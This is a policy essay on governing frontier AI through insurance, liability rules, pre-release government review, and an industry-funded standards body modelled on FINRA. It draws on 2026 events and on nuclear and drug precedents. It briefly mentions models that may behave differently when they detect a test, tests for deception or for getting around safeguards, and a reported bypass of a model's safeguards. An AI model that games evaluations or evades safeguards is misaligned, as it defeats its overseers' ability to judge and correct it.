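Suppose a developer has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm (both numbers are invented for illustration). The expected loss is 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million a year. An insurer covering the full $10 billion would charge at least that, plus its expenses and a return on the capital it has to hold.

If the developer has $2 billion in assets and no insurance, it can lose only $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $2 million a year. Suppose better containment would remove the danger for $6 million a year. Society would gain $10 million, but the developer would save only $2 million, so it has no financial reason to buy the containment. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof". If the developer had to carry $10 billion of cover, and the insurer cut the premium by $10 million in return for the containment, the developer would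 save a net $4 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites strong evidence of judgment-proof behaviour in cases of environmental damage, and evidence that compulsory insurance can improve how such firms behave.

Suppose the insurer was wrong and the true chance is 1 percent. The fair premium is then $100 million, so an insurer charging $10 million loses $90 million a year on average. But it probably won't discover its mistake soon, because the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99^10, or about 90 percent. In a decade without one, the insurer would collect $100 million, pay nothing, and take clients from a rival that had judged the risk correctly.

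This undercuts the claim that competition makes insurers accurate. Weil concedes this for extreme catastrophes, where an insurer would go bankrupt and so has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of extreme risks. But the insurer in the example might be able to pay $10 billion. It goes unpunished because disasters are rare, so the problem also affects risks that Weil expects insurers to price well.

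Overestimating a $10 million risk tenfold would raise the premium to $100 million, which could drive a careful small company out of business. Weil replies that if a developer can't afford the premium for what it is doing, the system is working, but that is true only if the premium roughly matches the risk.

The largest developers are also much richer than the one in the example. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. In 2025 a bill of that size would not have bankrupted Google or Meta, though it could have ruined many start-ups. Trout doubts that making Sam Altman or Elon Musk set aside $20 billion would change much, because competition for customers, overconfidence, and rivals' ability to copy safety research distort their companies' decisions more.

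Trout therefore prefers a narrow duty to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual, an insurer owned jointly by the developers. The mutual could fund research that benefits all of them, and no competitor could undercut it. The example supports Trout's view over Weil's here, but a mutual would again make developers responsible for checking one another, and the established ones might overcharge a newcomer. Trout would also stop companies from meeting the duty through a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive puts no outsider's money at risk.

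### Nuclear power under the Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover commercial reactors on their own at a price utilities could afford. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which has since grown into a layered insurance system. The amounts below come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025).

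| Who pays after an accident | How much |
|---|---|
| Private insurers | The first $500 million |
| The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to about $158 million for each reactor | About $15 billion more |
| The same owners, through a 5 percent surcharge | About $750 million more |
| Nobody automatically; Congress decides whether to provide relief | Anything beyond that |

The owners' liability ends at the top of the third layer, about $16.3 billion according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

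The private layer of insurance worked after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979. Insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had fled the area and later paid more than 600 families and individuals for lost wages. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of the cover then available. The lawsuits took much longer, and the last one ended in 2003.

The industry layer gives every owner a reason to care about the others' safety, because one carelessly run plant could cost each of them $158 million per reactor. No American accident has been expensive enough to test this layer. The liability cap encouraged private investment but left the public exposed to losses above it. The Congressional Research Service (2018) reports that critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, while supporters answer that victims get guaranteed money that ordinary lawsuits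 might not provide, or not as quickly.

It is less clear whether insurers made reactors safer. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, credits them with much of a more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents. Insurers' engineers inspect plants, and by the 1970s insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per year of reactor operation. Their estimate proved to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report had put the chance at 1 in 20,000. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but did this research before joining. The insurers' estimate is good evidence that they can price a danger with very little history. It doesn't show that they can replace a regulator, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every reactor and can shut one down.

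An AI version would also have far fewer members. The five best-known American developers would each owe $3 billion to raise the same $15 billion.

### The record of cyber insurance

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a less encouraging precedent, cyber insurance. Insurers have sold cover against hacking for more than two decades and have done little to make clients more secure, even though their own money was at stake. Victims kept most attacks secret, so insurers lacked data. Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed technical details, partly because clients disliked anything more intrusive, and mostly set premiums by a company's revenue or industry. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many clients' premiums doubled or tripled.

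These were the commercial pressures that Weil expects to produce careful inspections. Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved, since they now scan clients' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic controls, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. AI models, unlike reactors, are also cheap to test by attacking them. Even a crude premium based on a company's size would make reckless growth more expensive, though it would not reward the developer in the example for buying better containment. Weil would have insurers charge more when they are unsure of the risk, so that a developer could lower its premium by giving them more access.

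Insurers can also lower a client's legal bills without making anyone safer. After some hacks, lawyers supplied by insurers kept investigators from sharing their findings even with the client, because written findings could help a plaintiff. Trout proposes requiring disclosure and making developers liable without proof of fault, which would reduce the benefit of hiding evidence. American states adopted similar rules for workplace accidents in the 1910s, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Safer machinery may have contributed as much to that decline as insurers did.

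Even under strict liability, a victim must show whose model caused the damage. Schwarcz and Wolff note that the target of a cyberattack may never learn that an AI system wrote the malicious code. Hugging Face learned whose agent had attacked it only because OpenAI came forward. Without compulsory incident reports, a developer might never face the claims its insurer was supposed to price.

### Losses that arrive together or are too large

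A fire insurer can pay for one house because the others in town are still standing and their owners are paying premiums. But a flaw in a popular AI model could cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says insurers can't afford a mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses", according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Gregory Allen wrote that report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, with funding from Fathom, which promotes IVOs.

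CSIS suggests a layered federal backstop like the one for nuclear power. An industry group has sketched one with about $500 million of private cover and an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions. But CSIS says the nuclear comparison has limits, because reactors are in known locations and a reactor accident happens in one place. Congress would have to define an AI catastrophe in advance, or the parties would spend years in court over whether one had occurred.

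AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds for AI as another option. Investors put up money in advance, collect regular payments from the developer, and lose some or all of the money if a defined disaster happens. The money is available when victims need it, but the amount is still limited.

None of this would cover the worst cases. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate. For harm on that scale, Weil wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, based on the disaster that nearly happened. A jury in the Hugging Face case would then have to estimate how likely something far worse had been, which verifiers can't do reliably either. Weil argues more convincingly that containment and monitoring prevent both small and large accidents, so an insurer that required them to reduce ordinary claims would also reduce the risk of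 disasters it can't cover.

### What insurers sell and exclude in 2026

The required cover mostly doesn't exist yet. Munich Re sells policies against AI errors with limits of up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers want to buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth" (Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, 2026). OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025. CSIS reports that Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

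Most AI risk that insurers carry is "silent", meaning that an ordinary business policy neither includes nor excludes it. Many insurers want the option to exclude it. Since January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policies, has offered three clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 such exclusions filed across 49 states by mid-2026, but adds that few have reached customers. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleged that AI was used.

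Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think the alarm is exaggerated. Cyber insurance also began with tiny policies and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. According to GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), AI policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates on data, standards and monitoring.

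Until then, a law demanding $10 billion of cover would in effect ban frontier development for any company without its own captive insurer. It would also give great power to whoever set the figure, because an official who wanted to hurt a developer could raise the minimum for its kind of model beyond what anyone would sell. Congress could reduce this risk by writing the amounts into the statute and raising them on a fixed schedule as the market grows. Insurers would hold a similar power, because a developer they all refused to cover could not operate, and Weil describes no way to appeal. A refused developer could try another insurer if there were many, but under the single mutual that Trout prefers, it would need a right to challenge the decision.

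David Sacks, who is sceptical of outside assessments, has suggested that if executives ignored a danger flagged by their company's own controls under the White House accord, an insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover the executives' personal liability. This would need no new law. It would give executives a personal reason to act on internal warnings, but also a reason to keep them out of the records.

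### Courts and legislatures

No federal statute sets special liability rules for frontier AI, so most American claims rest on general state law, as California's suit against OpenAI does. Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what users post, may not protect AI companies, because their models help create the content. Contracts limit some claims. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, but those terms can't bind a third party like Hugging Face.

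The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier for victims to prove fault, then withdrew it in 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, covers software and AI. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court may presume a defect or causation if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Only individuals can claim, so the directive would not have helped Hugging Face. Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor whom CSIS quotes, thinks the revision keeps the limits that made the old directive ineffective.

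### Should verified companies get legal protection?

Some American states have considered reducing liability for developers that accept verification. Ohio's House Bill 628, still in committee in early August 2026, would have courts presume that a verified company is not liable for the kinds of harm its verifier assessed. A victim could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company had committed intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or concealed a serious risk it discovered later. California's SB 813 would also have let developers earn a liability shield, but Weil reports that it failed in 2026. Connecticut chose a milder rule for a voluntary pilot that starts in July 2027. A verifier's approval will count as evidence in court but will not decide the case.

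If a verifier had approved the 99 percent rule in the earlier example, the hospital would probably lose in Ohio even if it proved that the rule was careless. In Connecticut, the developer could cite the approval, the hospital could call experts to criticise it, and the jury would decide.

Supporters of a shield argue that companies won't volunteer for inspection without a reward, and that a developer which did what licensed experts asked should not face a jury's hindsight. The SAFETY Act of 2002 set a precedent by protecting makers of government-vetted antiterrorism technology from some lawsuits. Weil objects that a shield gives a company a reason to do whatever earns the certificate and nothing more. Once the verifier has approved the 99 percent rule, the developer saves little by blocking the accounts that keep asking for help with break-ins. If the developer also chose the verifier, the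 victim could lose in court because the verifier the developer paid was lenient.

CSIS answers that IVOs would need a public licence, whereas nobody supervised the rating agencies. That overstates the contrast, since the SEC had begun to oversee the agencies by 2007. CSIS is more persuasive when it argues that an insurer could use an IVO's report while still risking its own money on the policy. Weil would also let insurers hire outside evaluators, and thinks Congress could add compulsory insurance to the FRONTIER Act by amendment. The two proposals are therefore compatible if the insurer, not the developer, hires the verifier and the developer stays liable. The argument for a liability shield is also weaker under a compulsory system like the FRONTIER Act's, because the largest developers would have to accept inspection whether or not they were rewarded for it.

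## Government review before release

Instead of relying on private insurers and IVOs, the government could itself examine a model before its developer releases it. A US executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary review of this kind. Within four weeks, the Trump administration had in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit another to customers that officials approved.

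### How Mythos changed the administration's mind

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, that was unusually good at finding security flaws. It found thousands in major operating systems and web browsers that the software's makers did not know about, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Attackers could have used the model to find the same flaws. Anthropic therefore gave it only to select partners, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* counts roughly 50 partners at first and 200 by early June.

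No law required Anthropic to be this cautious with Mythos. California's SB 53, the only state law on frontier AI then in force, gave no agency the power to keep the model off the market. Anthropic decided whether to release it and which 50 organisations could start repairing their systems first. A small bank left off the list had nowhere to appeal.

The administration had opposed safety rules for AI, but Mythos and a similar OpenAI system alarmed it. Tom's Hardware reports that an early, unsigned draft of the order would have made the review mandatory. Trump planned to sign a later draft on May 21 but canceled the signing, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), the version Trump signed in June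 was nearly identical to the shelved one. Mondaq considers the biggest change to be the cut in the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

### What the order asks of developers

Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The threshold is classified. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The government's access therefore comes before even a limited release like that of Mythos.

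The order doesn't define "access" or call for a model's weights, so a developer could presumably let officials use the model on its own servers. It also covers only cyber abilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological virus would not qualify a model.

The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected them to build on the work of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. CAISI's testing began under President Biden and also covers biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic have had voluntary agreements with the office since 2024, according to *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* (The Decoder).

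The review is voluntary because the administration did not want to burden the industry, and the order rules out using it to create mandatory licensing. Trump would have struggled to require a licence for every new model by decree anyway, since Congress has passed no law providing for one. But the voluntary scheme also gives developers few protections. Mondaq points out that there are no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and the order creates no rights enforceable in court. A developer can't sue under the order if it thinks the NSA has misjudged its model or steered early access towards a friend of the president.

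*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agencies finished the detailed framework by August, but the White House would not disclose its contents. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the White House's August 4 meeting with developers, reports that the framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. This gap is odd because a developer can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall one that people have downloaded.

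### A voluntary system with orders attached

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Fable 5 was a more limited version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had released widely that week. The ban covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company cut off every customer to be sure of complying. By November it was selling a newer version of Fable.

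The letter gave no specific reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic believed that someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration had found only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Officials may have had better evidence, but they published none. The US government had helped test those safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so voluntary review did not protect the company.

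Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had approved, the first time the federal government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent officials the names of proposed customers and got feedback. About 20 companies had access at first. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI released the model widely on July 9, 13 days after the limited launch.

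A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". That may be true legally, but OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market. Gao quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who thinks a company has no room to refuse once the White House sees a security risk in its model.

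The thirteen-day delay was modest and may have allowed useful testing. The larger problem is that officials had no published grounds for the request, no deadline and no obligation to hear an appeal. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who proposed voluntary private verification in 2025, calls the result an "informal" licensing regime without firm limits on state power. Companies also still set their own limits. In September OpenAI restricted the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

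### What the compulsory bills would forbid

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants to replace requests with a legal duty. He told CBS News that government "should be the one testing it" (*N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*). He and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. An older Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal sounds similar but works very differently.

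| | American AI Security Act | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer may not do | Release a covered model, or a substantially modified one, before review | Release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without joining a testing programme |
| Who reviews | The NSA, under Commerce Department rules | The Energy Department |
| What the developer must do to release | Generally, carry out the NSA's recommendations | Take part and hand over what the department requests |
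| Time limit | 30 days, plus one extension of 30 | None |

The Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* contains no safety criteria that a model must meet before reaching consumers, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes the bill as having them. The Energy Department would test the model and write a report, but it would not approve or reject anything, so a developer could legally release a model that failed every test.

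The department could ask a developer for material including the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that held anything back could not release the model and would owe at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no maximum fine and no deadline for the department to finish its requests, so an official could delay a release by continuing to ask for documents. The bill provides no appeal, though a developer could still bring an ordinary lawsuit. Nor does it limit what the government may do with the weights. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress. It would also have to develop options for controlling superintelligence, which could include nationalization.

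Gottheimer's bill would give the reviewer, the NSA, more power and less time. According to MeriTalk, the agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release. This would protect a company from indefinite delay, but not from officials who recommend changes that nobody could make. MeriTalk mentions no special right of appeal, and in an ordinary lawsuit the government might withhold its classified reasons from the developer.

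The NSA's workload under the bill would depend on what counts as a substantial modification. If five developers each made four such changes a year and every review took 60 days, the NSA would have about three reviews under way at a time (20 × 60/365). If weekly updates counted, it would have more than 40, and many models would reach the public because the time for review ran out. Developers would also have to wait to release safety fixes if those counted as substantial.

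Both bills restrict release, not internal use, so neither would have forbidden the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### The licensing idea since 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's subcommittee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. That September, the two senators proposed licensing developers of advanced models through an independent oversight body. Under their 2025 bill, the government would instead gather evidence on whether to require licences.

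Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made the fullest early argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* in July 2023. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers can't reliably prevent misuse of released models, and that those models spread quickly. They wanted safety standards, a way for regulators to see what developers were doing, and enforcement. Regulators could, for example, enforce the standards by requiring a licence to deploy a model, or even to train one, but the paper warned that licensing could entrench large companies and invite regulatory capture.

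Some supporters of the idea later changed their positions. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. In June 2026 OpenAI called for compulsory testing by CAISI, which is closer to Altman's first position but weaker than requiring approval. Microsoft backed licences for developers in 2023, but Gao now groups it with Meta and Nvidia as opposing early limits on models themselves. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2023 paper while at OpenAI, now promotes private audits. Anthropic has come closest to supporting a government veto. While protesting the June ban, it said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law.

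Congress has considered such a veto before. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created an office to review models for national security risks and banned the release of risky ones, but it expired without a vote. In September 2026, three senators, including the Republican majority leader, were negotiating a bill that would let the government block some unsafe models and let developers challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). They had not agreed on how strong the power should be.

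### Drugs and reactors

The best-known success of prior approval is keeping thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, off the US market. Its American distributor applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1960. The law then let a drug go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The drug never went on sale in the US, though doctors had handed out samples. In 1962 Congress abolished automatic approval.

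Gottheimer's bill would bring back much the same rule, with the same 60-day maximum. Congress would have to decide whether an incomplete submission pauses the 60 days. If it does, a reviewer could extend a review by finding the submission incomplete, whether for good reason, as Kelsey did, or to stall a critic's model out of spite. If it doesn't, a developer could answer questions slowly until the time for review ends.

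The 1962 law also made companies prove that new drugs worked, and development slowed. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and had happened in other countries too. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, studied a 1992 law that sped up reviews by charging companies fees to pay for more reviewers. They estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner, and lost at most about 56,000 from drugs that the FDA later had to withdraw. People blame a regulator when a drug it approved causes harm, but rarely when patients die waiting for approval, so it has a reason to be slow.

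The 1962 drug rules benefited large firms. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) found that small drug companies became much less productive at research, while the biggest gained more from weaker competition than they lost. The Decoder expects compulsory AI reviews to have a similar effect, and they could also shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

Nuclear licensing involves the same trade-off at higher cost. American regulators generally required a strong containment building around a commercial reactor, and the one at Three Mile Island contained most of the radiation in 1979. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no such building. But NuScale, a newcomer with a small reactor design, spent more than $500 million preparing its application and waited six years, until January 2023, for certification. Rising costs ended its first planned project later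 that year, so licensing was not its only problem.

A 30-day AI review would be far shorter than any of these and would have much less evidence to draw on. The FDA can check whether patients in a controlled trial got better, and a pill stays the same after approval. AI reviewers have no comparable trial for the risk of catastrophe, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Prior approval is easier to defend when it depends on dangers that testers can demonstrate, such as a model's ability to write working attacks on hospital software, than when it depends on a general judgment that the model is safe.

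### When the reviewer wants the capability

The NSA protects government computers and breaks into foreign ones, and a model like Mythos is useful for both. American intelligence agencies were already using AI companies' models widely in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told them to adopt AI rapidly, ML Strategies reports. The executive order would give the NSA up to a month with such a model before private companies could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

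For years the National Security Agency used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for spying, and it warned Microsoft only after someone stole the tool it used to exploit the flaw. In 2017 other attackers used the stolen tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. The June order partly guards against a repeat by letting developers set conditions on how the government uses their models and by creating a Treasury-led clearinghouse to get flaws repaired. Outsiders can't tell how well either measure works because the framework is secret.

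Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. If officials apply a classified threshold more strictly to a critical company than to a friendly one, neither company can compare its treatment with the other's. Gao reports that five Democratic senators asked the White House in the summer for its standards and the basis of the ban on Anthropic's models.

### The request to pause cryptography research

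In December 2026 the press reported that the NSA had asked AI companies to pause some of their research on encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages and bank transfers private. According to *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, a Turkish summary of reporting by Axios, the companies had told the NSA and CAISI that their models were advancing on the underlying problems much faster than expected. The companies could not yet break the encryption in use but thought they might be getting close, given enough computing power. According to the same reporting, the NSA was examining unreleased models more extensively than the public knew and sometimes slowing their development.

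The NSA wanted any further work limited to small teams that coordinated closely with it, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed a new and valid discovery but saw no immediate danger. The discovery was apparently more serious than the attacks Anthropic had already published, which weakened a proposed signature scheme and a simplified version of a common cipher but affected no system in use.

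In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, though not in the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

There was a good reason for the NSA's request. Security researchers routinely keep a serious flaw quiet until people can repair it, and replacing encryption across the internet takes years. But the NSA also reads foreign communications, so it may gain from a flaw that stays secret and unrepaired. A pause at a few American companies would not stop foreign laboratories from finding the same thing. The NSA's director also decides which models the June order covers, and its parent department had blacklisted Anthropic. The companies'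 statement suggests that they felt able to go on working. The public still doesn't know exactly what the agency asked for or which companies complied.

### What only a government can do

Gottheimer argues for government testing partly because officials have security clearances that outside testers lack. Officials know, for example, which hospitals and power grids foreign hackers are trying to enter. A government can also compel a developer to cooperate, whereas a voluntary review covers only willing companies, which may not be the ones to worry about.

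A case from the 1970s supports both this argument and the fear of the NSA. IBM designed a cipher that became the American standard. It resisted a method of attack that IBM and the NSA knew about but kept secret, and that academic researchers did not publish until around 1990. This protected the public better than any open review could have. But the NSA also persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every possible key.

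The NSA's classified knowledge is a reason to let it test AI models, but not to let it decide whether they can be released. It could pass its results to a civilian agency, which would make that decision. If the agency refused a release, it would have to give the developer as much of its reasoning as secrecy allowed and defend the refusal before a judge cleared to see the rest. The judge could catch an official who had no evidence, but exaggeration would be harder to detect because the developer could not fully answer evidence it had not seen.

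## An industry-funded standards body

A civilian agency that decided which models could go on sale would need experts whom the government struggles to hire. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that AI companies pay for those experts through a private standards body under federal supervision. The template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun planning a version without federal supervision.

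### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wants industry to provide most of the standards body's funding, so that it can attract top technical staff and afford large-scale tests. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The federal government would oversee the body, but Hassabis doesn't name the agency or explain what it could overrule.

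The body would decide which models count as frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks, not by the computing power used to train them. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would therefore be covered if it scored high enough. But a developer that wanted to avoid review could tune a model to score just below the threshold. Hassabis expects developers to want their models tested, because being tested would carry prestige. That may be true while the review is voluntary, but it is less likely to be true once a failed test can keep a product off the market.

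The tests would check for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and other high-risk fields, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. They would also cover good practice, such as watermarking AI-generated images and writing out a model's reasoning in text people can read. The body would update its tests about every three months at first. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so nobody could train a model to pass them.

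In the first phase, developers would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Hassabis doesn't explain who would declare the tests reliable, what score would count as a pass or how a developer could appeal. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger warranted one.

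The compulsory test would apply only to models being released, so it would not have covered the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The body would encourage, but not require, companies to secure their systems and vet their staff.

### How FINRA polices brokers

FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, a private body with legal authority to regulate its own industry. Congress authorized such bodies for brokers in 1938, and FINRA took its present form in 2007. It has a staff of about 4,000 and oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers. A firm that trades securities for the public generally has to join and pay fees, which cover most of FINRA's budget of roughly $1.4 billion a year.

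The SEC, the federal markets regulator, supervises FINRA and normally must approve its rules. FINRA's examiners inspect firms, and its hearing panels can fine, suspend or expel them. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In recent years FINRA has imposed about $50 million to $100 million in fines and barred around 200 people from the industry each year. Its largest penalty, against the trading app Robinhood in 2021, was a $57 million fine plus about $12.6 million for customers.

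The main advantage of this arrangement is greater capacity to oversee firms. In 2011 the SEC examined about 8 percent of investment advisers, who have no equivalent of FINRA, while more than half of brokerages had an examination that year. FINRA can also pay more than the civil service.

It is harder to tell how well FINRA protects investors, because there has been no comparable national market without it. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied FINRA's public records for 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7 percent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new offences. About half lost their jobs after an offence, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year. So FINRA let many repeat offenders keep working, though its records made the study possible.

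FINRA also missed one of the largest frauds of its time. A committee of its board concluded in 2009 that staff had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's $7 billion Ponzi scheme from 2003 onwards and had not followed them up properly. The SEC, which supervises FINRA, did no better, although its examiners had suspected Stanford since 1997.

Brokers' misconduct leaves missing money and angry customers, but an AI standards body would have to find dangers that had not yet hurt anyone. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that early access to every developer's models would also make such a body one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

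### The limit on private power

The Constitution limits how much public power Congress can give private bodies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the producers of most of the country's coal, together with miners' representatives, set working hours for every mine. The Court objected that some firms would be regulating their own competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a government commission made the decisions.

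FINRA ran into this limit in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*. Alpine, a small Utah brokerage, was fighting an expulsion order when FINRA accused it of breaking a related order and began a fast-track case to expel it. The expulsion would have taken effect immediately and could have put Alpine out of business before the SEC reviewed the case. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled that Alpine would probably win its argument that expelling it before SEC review gave a private body too much power. The court let FINRA continue its hearing but barred it from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline to request a review had passed.

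The court didn't rule on Alpine's broader claim that FINRA's officials exercise government power without a constitutional appointment. Judge Justin Walker, who dissented in part, would have stopped the whole proceeding. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

That month the Supreme Court also upheld the role of a private company that helps run federal phone and internet subsidies, because the company only advises and the Federal Communications Commission decides. Then it told three appeals courts to reconsider their rulings on a private authority that regulates horse racing. One of them had rejected the original scheme in 2022 because the supervising agency could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the agency that power within weeks. In 2024 the same court still found the authority's enforcement powers unconstitutional, though two other courts had disagreed.

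### What a lawful AI version would need

A voluntary review needs no new law. For the compulsory phase, Congress would have to make passing the test a condition of release and give a federal agency real authority over the body, including the power to change its rules.

When a model fails the test, refusing to approve it could resemble an expulsion if the company is about to launch it as its main product. *Alpine* therefore suggests that a refusal should not take effect until the agency has reviewed it. But if the developer could release the model during the review, the test would not stop it. Congress could solve this by having the body recommend a refusal and the agency decide within a short deadline, such as two weeks. The developer could then challenge a refusal in court.

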